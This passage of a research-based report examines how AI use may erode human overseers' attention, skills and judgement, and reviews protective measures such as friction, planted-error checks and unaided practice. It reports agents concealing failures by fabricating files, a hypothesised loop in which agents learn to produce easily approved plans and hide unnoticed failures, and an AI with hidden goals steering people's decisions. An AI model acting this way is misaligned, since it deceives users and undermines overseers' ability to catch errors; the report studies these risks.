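| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors performed about the same once AI was removed as they had before it was introduced. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction. The figures for the experienced doctors are more reliable, and they make a decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely.

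Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off. A temporary effect fits a lapse of attention better than a lost skill.

Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never handed any work to the AI. Their detection rate did not rise when they used it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such doctors may be reluctant to use such a tool effectively. If they largely ignored it, they kept practising as before, and their results are weak evidence about people who do rely on AI.

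In the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Pedersen and colleagues call the results of a separate three-year study by Okumura and colleagues "reassuring". They report that doctors' detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. But they add that doctors can improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. At least in medicine, then, the direct evidence that AI makes experts lose skills comes from a single before-and-after comparison, and there is a serious alternative explanation for its result.

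### Skills that learners never acquire

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it, and could find errors in such code. People need these skills to supervise an AI that writes code.

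The AI group scored 17 percent lower than the people who worked alone. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so the average AI user did worse than roughly three quarters of those who worked alone. The AI group did not finish significantly faster either. Most participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so even experienced people can fail to learn something new when AI does the work.

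Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. People who handed the coding over to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Those who had the AI generate the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have preferred to ask for explanations. The groups were small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study does not show whether the gap would last. Both researchers had ties to Anthropic, which sells AI for coding, so the company's interests would, if anything, have favoured a different result.

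A person's assisted work can hide such a gap. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for what a person can do unaided before a period of using AI and *K*₁ for what they can do unaided afterwards. Learning is the difference:

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Companies that provide AI assistants can see what people produce with them, but that doesn't reveal Δ*K*. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how they would do alone. The researchers varied the cost of asking, but participants still had some choice about whether to ask, so weaker puzzle-solvers may have asked more. A hospital could likewise overestimate trainee pharmacists' skill if it judged them on answers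 they wrote with the chatbot's help.

Fan's review of the trials shows that the effect of AI help on people's later unaided work depends heavily on what the AI does. In one trial with about a thousand secondary-school students, access to an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. Among students whose version gave hints instead of solutions, practice scores rose by 127 percent, and exam scores were not detectably worse than the control group's. In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help also harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions.

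Other trials found that people learned more with AI. In a supervised test with 211 participants, those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group when tested without it, enough to lift an average person above about 61 percent of that group. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy and an AI assessed their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, though the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

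The trials therefore support a narrower version of the claim about practice, that people tend to learn less when the AI does the thinking for them, but not simply because AI is present. Fan treats even this as a strong candidate, not an established finding, because researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools but have never randomly assigned how much thinking they did themselves. Fan's account could also apply to the pharmacists, since a reviewer who works out her own answer before reading the chatbot's is still practising.

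Nobody knows how far this affects whole professions. Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim about the whole population in either direction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that, among competitive programmers, newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with AI help, while established users have not changed how they practise. It does not claim that AI caused the difference. If the pattern is real, newcomers like Ben are the people to watch, because they will oversee AI when today's experts retire.

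### Tired approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that weak oversight could change the AI. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, which means that people judge the model's outputs and training makes the approved kind more likely. The proposed feedback loop has four steps:

1. A tired overseer approves an agent's plan because it reads smoothly.
2. The developer's system records the approval as a success.
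3. Training on many such approvals makes the agent produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim.
4. These plans give the next overseer less to question, so she approves even more readily.

This could happen without any developer intending it. Developers want correct actions that somebody has properly checked, but approval is easy to measure, and the problem could arise whenever the two differ. An agent could also learn which failures people rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures from their users, for instance by fabricating files.

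The loop is a hypothesis; Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and present no data of their own showing that it happens. They cite research in which users preferred models that agreed with them too readily, which makes the third step plausible. The second step is the least certain, because a developer might train its agents on whether the finished code works rather than on whether a user clicked "approve". Anthropic's figures show that people approve dangerous commands, but not that those approvals affect later models.

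Mitchell and colleagues argue that users often like outputs that discourage scrutiny, because a fluent and confident answer is pleasant to read. This is their reply to a defence of training on human feedback, which holds that users could mark such outputs down. They accept that approvals can be useful for training if developers audit them against an independent measure of the quality of oversight. A developer could test the feedback loop by training one copy of a model on approvals from the first minutes of users' sessions and another on approvals from the last minutes. The developer would then compare how many planted errors people catch in each copy's work.

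### Will people adapt?

One objection is that the effects are real but modest, and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, redesigning work around today's findings would address a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, search engines return results for the user to evaluate, while agents take actions the user has to authorise, and following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a web page. Second, people are already reporting that their attention and thinking have suffered, and an early study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Third, agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

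The reply about search engines is the best of these. People need feedback to learn whom or what to trust, and a user who approves a bad command may not find out for weeks, if ever. The reports and the brain study are weaker evidence because neither measures whether people miss more errors.

Rapid progress in AI gives overseers little time to adjust, but better systems also make fewer errors for them to miss. The World Economic Forum article cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 percent. The best model's score rose from 39 percent in late 2023 to about 94 percent in 2026. As the worked example shows, the net effect of this progress depends on how good the overseers were at the start and how much worse they get.

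People adapt, but not always by checking more carefully. Many Claude Code users wrote rules to avoid its permission prompts. The Norwegian doctors are a more encouraging case because, after months of using AI, they worked as well without it as they had before.

The objection is strongest for experienced people, because the evidence that they lose skills is thin and any apparent loss may pass when they stop using the AI. It is weaker for attention, because people miss a lot in routine review from the start, and Anthropic's data shows no sign that more prompts make them better at it. It is weakest for learners who let the AI do their thinking, because they have no earlier skill to recover and may not adapt until someone teaches them.

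None of these studies followed people overseeing an AI system for a year or more and measured what share of its errors they caught, so the full argument is plausible but unproven. For the hospital, the findings so far give more reason to worry about pharmacists who train alongside the chatbot than about those who spent 20 years answering questions themselves.

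## Manipulation, dependence and overload

The judgement of ordinary people, like that of pharmacists and regulators, limits what AI systems and their owners can do. Patients can ignore a chatbot's advice, customers can stop paying for the chatbot, and voters can elect a government that restricts it. These people aren't trained as overseers, but companies and governments still have to take their decisions into account.

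Suppose a town has to decide whether the hospital's chatbot should replace its night pharmacist. The council invites written comments and then holds a vote. AI could weaken the town's judgement in three ways:

- *Manipulation* means steering a decision by means that bypass a person's judgement. The company that sells the chatbot might run a second one that tells residents, falsely, that the pharmacist has harmed patients.
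- *Dependence* means no longer being able or willing to decide unaided. One resident asks a chatbot how to vote, as she does with most decisions, and follows its answer.
- *Overload* means having more to assess than a person or body can handle. The council receives 4,000 comments, many of them written by AI, and has two clerks and a week to read them.

These threats need different remedies. Publishing the pharmacist's record would expose the lie, but it wouldn't help a resident who doesn't want to decide, and it would give the clerks another document to read. The threats can also combine. A resident with too much to read may leave the choice to a chatbot, and the chatbot's owner can then steer her.

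### Hidden goals and a second opinion

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts and exploits biases in how people think. They tested how often a language model with a hidden goal achieves that goal, and whether a second model can help people resist. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand.

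Each of the 120 participants made four decisions while chatting with an AI: whom to hire, which files a coding agent could open, which business strategy to pitch, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants had a *warden*, a weaker model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block or change anything the AI wrote.

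Participants made the choice the AI wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The warden clearly helped in three of the four scenarios, but the 19-point fall in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant.

The 65.4 percent probably overstates the AI's influence, because it includes anyone who would have made the same choice anyway. The 35-point fall is better evidence, because it comes from comparing people who faced the same adversary with and without a warden. But it doesn't show why the warden worked. Participants may have followed its advice, or its presence may have made them warier.

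When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden reduced the share of participants who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, it often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether a warden improves decisions overall therefore depends on how common hidden goals are. If a share *p* of AI advisers have one, and every bad decision does equal harm, the benefits and costs balance when

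35.0 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.20. On these figures, a warden would do more good than harm only if at least one adviser in five had a hidden goal. The threshold would be lower where manipulation is the costlier mistake. In the file scenario, for example, the adversary wanted access to the user's whole home directory, while a needless warning usually led people to share a few specific files instead.

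Counting final decisions also can't show whether the AI manipulated anyone, because an AI can pursue a bad goal with honest arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures how readily a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The paper extends tests that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Persuasion by volume

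The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

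| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and the best persuader could win £1,000.

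The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims they made explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

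It is hard to say whether this is manipulation. The AI gave reasons, which looks like rational persuasion, but it made 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, which is far too many to check. Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims persuade more. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person, in which case she is still using her own judgement. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case the AI is persuading them by overloading them.

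When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An effect that fades over months could still matter in the week before the town's vote. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show how much chatbots influence people in ordinary use.

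### Asking the chatbot to decide

The best available data on ordinary use come from Anthropic's own product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published the rates of severe cases in plain form:

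| What the conversation showed | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 | A user can't get through the day without Claude |

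The last row comes closest to dependence. Some of these users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Milder signs of reliance, such as habitual checking, appeared in about one conversation in 150. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

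In most of these cases, users asked Claude questions like "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Claude told them. Nobody was steering them. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliges. Dependence can therefore arise without a hidden goal, and a warden that looks for one could miss the dependence.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every loss of skill as disempowerment. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not worse off in their sense. Deference isn't always a problem either. The resident who asks a chatbot how to vote may have explained her priorities and asked which option fits them, in which case she has delegated the research but still makes the decision herself.

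The rates are rough estimates. The automated ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a human might have rated many "severe" cases "moderate". Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would account for about two thirds of the reported rate. But the study probably undercounts actual harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

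A transcript can't show what someone could do without the AI. The trials of deskilling among professionals tested this by taking the AI away, which Sharma and colleagues did not do. They found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but could not tell whether people were using Claude differently or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

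### Institutions that fall behind

Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, extends the idea of overload from individuals to governments. He defines guardrails as "regulatory frameworks and societal norms that protect against cognitive exploitation and systemic risks". These are mostly policy guardrails in form, but they have the purpose of a protective framework, because they are meant to keep people and institutions able to judge. His argument is circular by design:

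1. AI adds to what people and institutions have to assess, through synthetic media, feeds designed to hold attention, and systems that are hard to understand.
2. Overloaded people and institutions make worse decisions.
3. Overloaded institutions therefore govern AI badly, or leave it to the market.
4. Badly governed AI adds further to the load.

If a hypothetical agency can properly assess 20 AI systems a year and companies submit 50, it will have a backlog of 90 after three years. It could avoid this backlog by giving each system only 40 percent of the time a proper assessment takes, but it would then miss more problems. If AI tools doubled the agency's speed, the backlog would still grow by ten systems a year, and the same tools might help companies submit more.

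Lahlou's guardrails include mandatory documentation and independent audits for high-risk systems, limits on how platforms promote harmful content, a right to disconnect from work, and stronger support for people who lose their jobs. He includes this support because, he argues, people under economic stress have less attention left for public questions.

The argument is plausible, but Lahlou presents no new data and leaves developing a measure of societal overload to future work. He relies heavily on Green for the claim that institutions can't keep up, but Green's evidence mostly concerns individuals judging individual cases, not parliaments or regulators. The audits could also add to the overload, because someone has to read each report. They would reduce an agency's load only if the agency trusted the auditors enough not to repeat their work.

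### Losing influence without being overloaded

People could also lose control of institutions that work smoothly and have plenty of time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary, step-by-step progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, here meaning a lasting loss of human influence over the systems that run society. In outline:

1. AI becomes able to do more of the work that keeps the economy, culture and other social systems running.
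2. Organisations replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better.
3. These systems come to depend less on people's participation.
4. People therefore have less power to keep the systems in line with human values.

People can lose influence without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. The town's residents might understand the chatbot perfectly and still lose influence over the hospital, because the hospital no longer employs local staff who could refuse to work. Lahlou's remedies would help residents judge the hospital's decisions but not change them.

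This too is an argument rather than a measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The third step is also uncertain, since voters and courts can constrain an institution even if it doesn't need people's labour.

The Claude data neither confirm nor refute the argument. Two of the four researchers behind *Who's in Charge?*, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?*, the later paper, accepts that people could lose influence over society whether or not they lose their individual judgement. It also proposes an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it. If the assisted workers produce more but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those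 values while humans are still doing it.

### Is it paternalistic to protect adults from influence?

Adults are entitled to hear bad arguments, change their minds and take advice from whomever they like. A government with the power to ban "manipulative" AI could apply the label to arguments it dislikes. A ban might also deprive the public of benefits. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed and help small charities compete with richer rivals. Lahlou himself accepts that restricting what platforms promote can conflict with freedom of expression.

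Users also seem to like the conversations that this protection would prevent. In the Claude data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues accept that this could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, and stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that the user made an informed choice.

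The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that preserving people's means to judge what they hear is different from limiting what they may hear. The council could forbid the company's chatbot to discuss the vote, or it could publish the pharmacist's record, give residents another month, and offer a warden to anyone who wants one. The second approach leaves residents free to hear the company's case and believe it. Wachowiak and colleagues designed their warden to give advice that users can ignore for this reason.

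The difference is not always clear. A law that made political chatbots write at human length and speed wouldn't ban any argument, and the persuasion experiments suggest it would remove most of the AI's advantage. But it would also restrict how much anyone could say through a chatbot, and a resident who wanted all 37 claims at once couldn't get them.

A warden can also influence people. In the investment scenario, it reinforced some participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome and suggested that advice about expected returns might be manipulative. How much risk to accept depends partly on personal values, so the warden was favoring some values over others. Participants rated it 3.9 out of 5 for trust. If most of a town used the same warden, whoever ran it could sway the vote, and residents might come to depend on it as others depend on a chatbot.

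Chatbots that protect users' judgement raise a similar problem. If a woman asks Claude whether she was wrong to leave her husband, Sharma and colleagues would prefer that Claude help her work out what she values. But she may want a blunt opinion, and withholding one limits what she hears. The researchers make an exception for users in acute crisis, whose immediate safety comes first, but this also requires the chatbot to decide who is in crisis.

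Letting people turn the protection off would answer much of the objection. But it would also make the protection less effective for the people who most need it, because a user who is pleased with a false belief has little reason to leave the protection on.

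## Measures that protect oversight ability

A hospital can require its pharmacists to use protections that a private user could switch off. It can also change their hours, their training and what it rewards them for. A protective framework combines such steps, so most of its measures change how people work with the model rather than the model itself.

Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that overseeing AI wears down the overseer, list these measures in a position paper. Some are for developers, who decide what a reviewer sees and when, and others are for the organisation that uses the AI, which sets the schedule and assigns the roles. The paper includes no new experiment. Most of the ideas come from older research on automation and psychology, and the team marks a few as its own proposals.

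| Measure | What it mainly protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction, such as recording one's own view first | Attention | Tested in experiments, with mixed results |
| Asking for approval only where judgement is needed | Attention and time | Proposed, with indirect support |
| Monitoring reviewers, for example with planted errors | Nothing directly, but it reveals a decline | Proposed for AI, with precedents elsewhere |
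| Regular work without AI | Knowledge | Proposed for AI, with support from aviation |
| Breaks and rotation | Attention | Proposed for AI, with indirect support |
| Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval | Motivation | Proposed |

None of these measures gives an overseer authority. Even if a pharmacist catches every mistake, the hospital must separately grant them the power to withdraw a wrong answer.

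### Friction before a decision

Deliberate friction is a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. The hospital could hide the chatbot's reply about ibuprofen until the pharmacist has typed her own. If she writes "no" and the chatbot wrote "yes", she will find the disagreement hard to overlook. Her answers also leave a record of how well she would have done without the chatbot.

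This form of friction is a remedy for *anchoring*, the tendency of people who see an answer before forming their own to shift toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this effect by comparing pathologists' estimates, with and without AI advice, of the share of tumour cells in an image. On average, the advice moved their estimates about halfway toward the AI's. A pathologist who would have said 40 percent, and saw the AI suggest 60, would typically end up near 50. That shift is sensible if the AI is as accurate as she is, but harmful when the AI is badly wrong. The effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

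Researchers call interventions of this kind *cognitive forcing functions*. The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which recruited people online and analysed the results of 199 of them. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right three quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the meal's main source of carbohydrates.

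Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, along with an explanation. One version of this design also warned them when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI. Each person tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

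These were the results for finding the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

| | Correct | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

When people were forced to think, their share of correct answers more than tripled, but they still did much worse than people with no AI, who got 49 percent of the same questions right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

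Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs did not significantly improve performance. Participants found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with them and 56 percent with ordinary explanations. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with the forcing designs, at roughly 67 percent compared with 72, though Buçinca and colleagues did not report testing that difference.

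If those rough figures carried over to a chatbot that is wrong 2 percent of the time, adding friction to every answer would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of advice to a patient on blood thinners, but it is unlikely for a question about visiting hours.

Participants disliked the forcing designs, but the evidence for this is less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests. They rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system again were also lower, but not significantly. The stronger evidence is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

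Much of the dislike came from people high in *need for cognition*, the psychological term for enjoying demanding mental work. They trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary explanations, but benefited the most from them. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both parts of the task right rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. If a hospital introduced such a design, the pharmacists it helped most might therefore also complain the most.

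The participants were laypeople choosing ingredients, and the whole study took them about 15 minutes. It can't show whether the benefit would last through a year of reviewing transcripts.

Later studies are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

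People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than the group that asked "what if", but not significantly better than the control group, which clicked "Proceed". In a statistical model that adjusted for the tasks and the participants' traits, their odds of giving accurate feedback were lower than the control group's. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is true of the ranking among the groups, but the experiment does not establish that it works better than clicking "Proceed". Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

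Recording one's own view first can also lower performance. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who diagnosed cases with AI as a first opinion, with AI as a second opinion, or with conventional resources only. The AI-first group scored 85 percent, the AI-second group 82 percent, and the group without AI 75 percent. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so its advice was mostly good, and people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to accept good advice. If more of the advice had been faulty, the AI-second group might have done better.

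*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, finds that attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed results, and that explanations have often made people rely on it too much. This bears on a common objection to the whole inventory, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem without any friction. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but reply that people rarely study each explanation, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

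Friction may also fail with the people who need it most. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), an interview-style study of six designers, one participant copied the AI's output word for word when nothing slowed them down, and rejected the friction outright. Six people are too few to support a general claim, but an employer could expect some staff to look for ways around an extra step.

### Fewer approvals, with more time for each

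Unlike friction, which adds work to a decision, decision design removes decisions that don't need a person, so that reviewers can focus on the rest. The hospital could let the chatbot act alone within set limits, for example to move a routine appointment by a day. Software could check facts that need no judgement, such as whether a dose is within the printed maximum. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so the reviewer can see how they fit.

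Suppose a pharmacist has 90 minutes to check 90 transcripts. She can read each for one minute, or have software select the 30 riskiest and read those for three minutes each. Suppose also that she catches 40 percent of the errors in transcripts she reads for one minute and 80 percent in those she reads for three. She then catches more errors by reading fewer transcripts only if the 30 selected contain more than half of all the errors.

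Mitchell and colleagues describe no experiment that compares the two arrangements for AI agents. The test with dangerous commands in Claude Code offers indirect support, because it showed that people review long streams of routine requests badly. The hospital would also have to send the pharmacist a random sample of the transcripts that the sorting software classified as safe, to find out what the software misses.

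### Forty planted errors

Approval records can't show whether a reviewer is alert, so an employer can plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an employer could give a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or retraining.

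Suppose the hospital plants 40 invented transcripts with wrong answers among the 2,000 that a pharmacist reads in her first month, and another 40 in her sixth.

| | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 36 of 40 | 90% | about 77–96% |
| Sixth month | 26 of 40 | 65% | about 50–78% |

Each interval gives the range of underlying catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. Both are wide because 40 errors is a small sample. Their slight overlap is weak evidence that the fall was due to chance, because comparing two separate intervals is a poor test of whether two rates differ. The 95 percent interval for the fall itself runs from about 7 to 42 percentage points, so it excludes zero.

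The hospital could conclude that this pharmacist probably got worse at catching planted errors, by an amount that might be modest or very large, but it could not tell why. The errors in the sixth month may have been harder, which the hospital can guard against by writing all 80 in advance and assigning them to the two months at random. She may have been tired, in which case she should do better on a test after a few days off. Or she may have forgotten some pharmacology, which would show when she answered similar questions without the chatbot.

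A fall this large is also more likely to occur by chance when the hospital tests more people. If it tested 20 pharmacists whose ability had stayed at around 78 percent, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would show such a fall. The hospital should therefore repeat the test before retraining anyone, let alone disciplining them.

The catch rate for planted errors is also not the same as the rate for real ones. If 1 percent of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the 2,000 transcripts contain about 20 real errors, and adding 40 planted ones triples the total. A pharmacist who keeps finding mistakes may look harder for them. That would be useful, but the test would overstate her ordinary performance if the hospital later stopped planting errors. The hospital also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected every transcript would catch all 40 planted errors.

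An employer can also track less intrusive signals, such as whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The last signal is Mitchell and colleagues' own proposal. All three are ambiguous, because a reviewer may also speed up, agree more and ask less when the AI has improved. Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer knows the right answer.

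### Practice without the AI

Regular work without AI is a remedy for lost knowledge. A pharmacist might answer patients' questions without the chatbot one morning a week. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this would also protect the organisation, which might otherwise have nobody who understands the work well enough to supervise it.

Aviation adopted this idea years before AI chatbots became common. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, sent airlines a safety alert about manual flying. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when something goes wrong. It encouraged airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and to let pilots practise it on ordinary flights, for example when the workload is low.

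The alert is advisory and sets no minimum number of hours. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots fly manually. A hospital that encouraged practice without recording it would have the same difficulty.

Practice also has to cover the right skill. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. For a pharmacist, the equivalent task is probably working out whether two drugs interact, so typing up the chatbot's advice by hand would be of little use as practice.

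A short spell of unaided work may also restore attention. In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy asked people to watch an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. The participants missed many of the automation's failures. After doing the engine task themselves for ten minutes, they detected significantly more. This is encouraging, but the failures were simple ones on a display, and detecting an error in a fluent paragraph is a different task.

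When pharmacists work without the chatbot, they may make mistakes that it might have prevented, which puts patients at risk. Airlines can reduce the equivalent risk by having pilots practise in simulators or in quiet conditions. A hospital could have pharmacists answer old questions for which it already knows the correct advice. This would be safer than practising on current patients and would also test the pharmacists' knowledge.

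### Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers

Employers who schedule breaks and rotation assume that reviewers will tire. They can end a session before attention declines, move people between assisted and unassisted work, or divide a long task among several reviewers so that no one has to stay alert throughout. These measures don't depend on the reviewer noticing that her judgement has slipped.

Professionals' decisions may change over a working day. Berkey (2024), in a book review for *Family Medicine*, cites studies in which surgeons scheduled fewer patients for operations near the end of a shift and doctors ordered fewer tests as the day went on. The decisions didn't necessarily get worse, and such studies don't test whether a break would reverse the change.

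A break can at best restore a reviewer's performance to its level at the start of a session, which was already poor in Anthropic's test of Claude Code. Presenting the commands differently might have helped those testers more.

Separating roles addresses reviewers' motivation. If the manager who introduced the chatbot earns a bonus for each patient it serves, she should not also decide whether its answers are good enough. The hospital could give that decision to a pharmacist who neither gains nor loses by approving them. It would also have to drop targets that reward quick acceptance, like the welfare clerk's bonus for each closed case. And someone has to reward careful work, because a reviewer with no stake may have little reason to try hard.

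Having one person request a task and another approve it conflicts with the design of most AI agents, because the person who wants the task done usually also approves each step. A company can require a colleague to review the result, but someone working alone can't separate the roles.

### What EU law requires of employers

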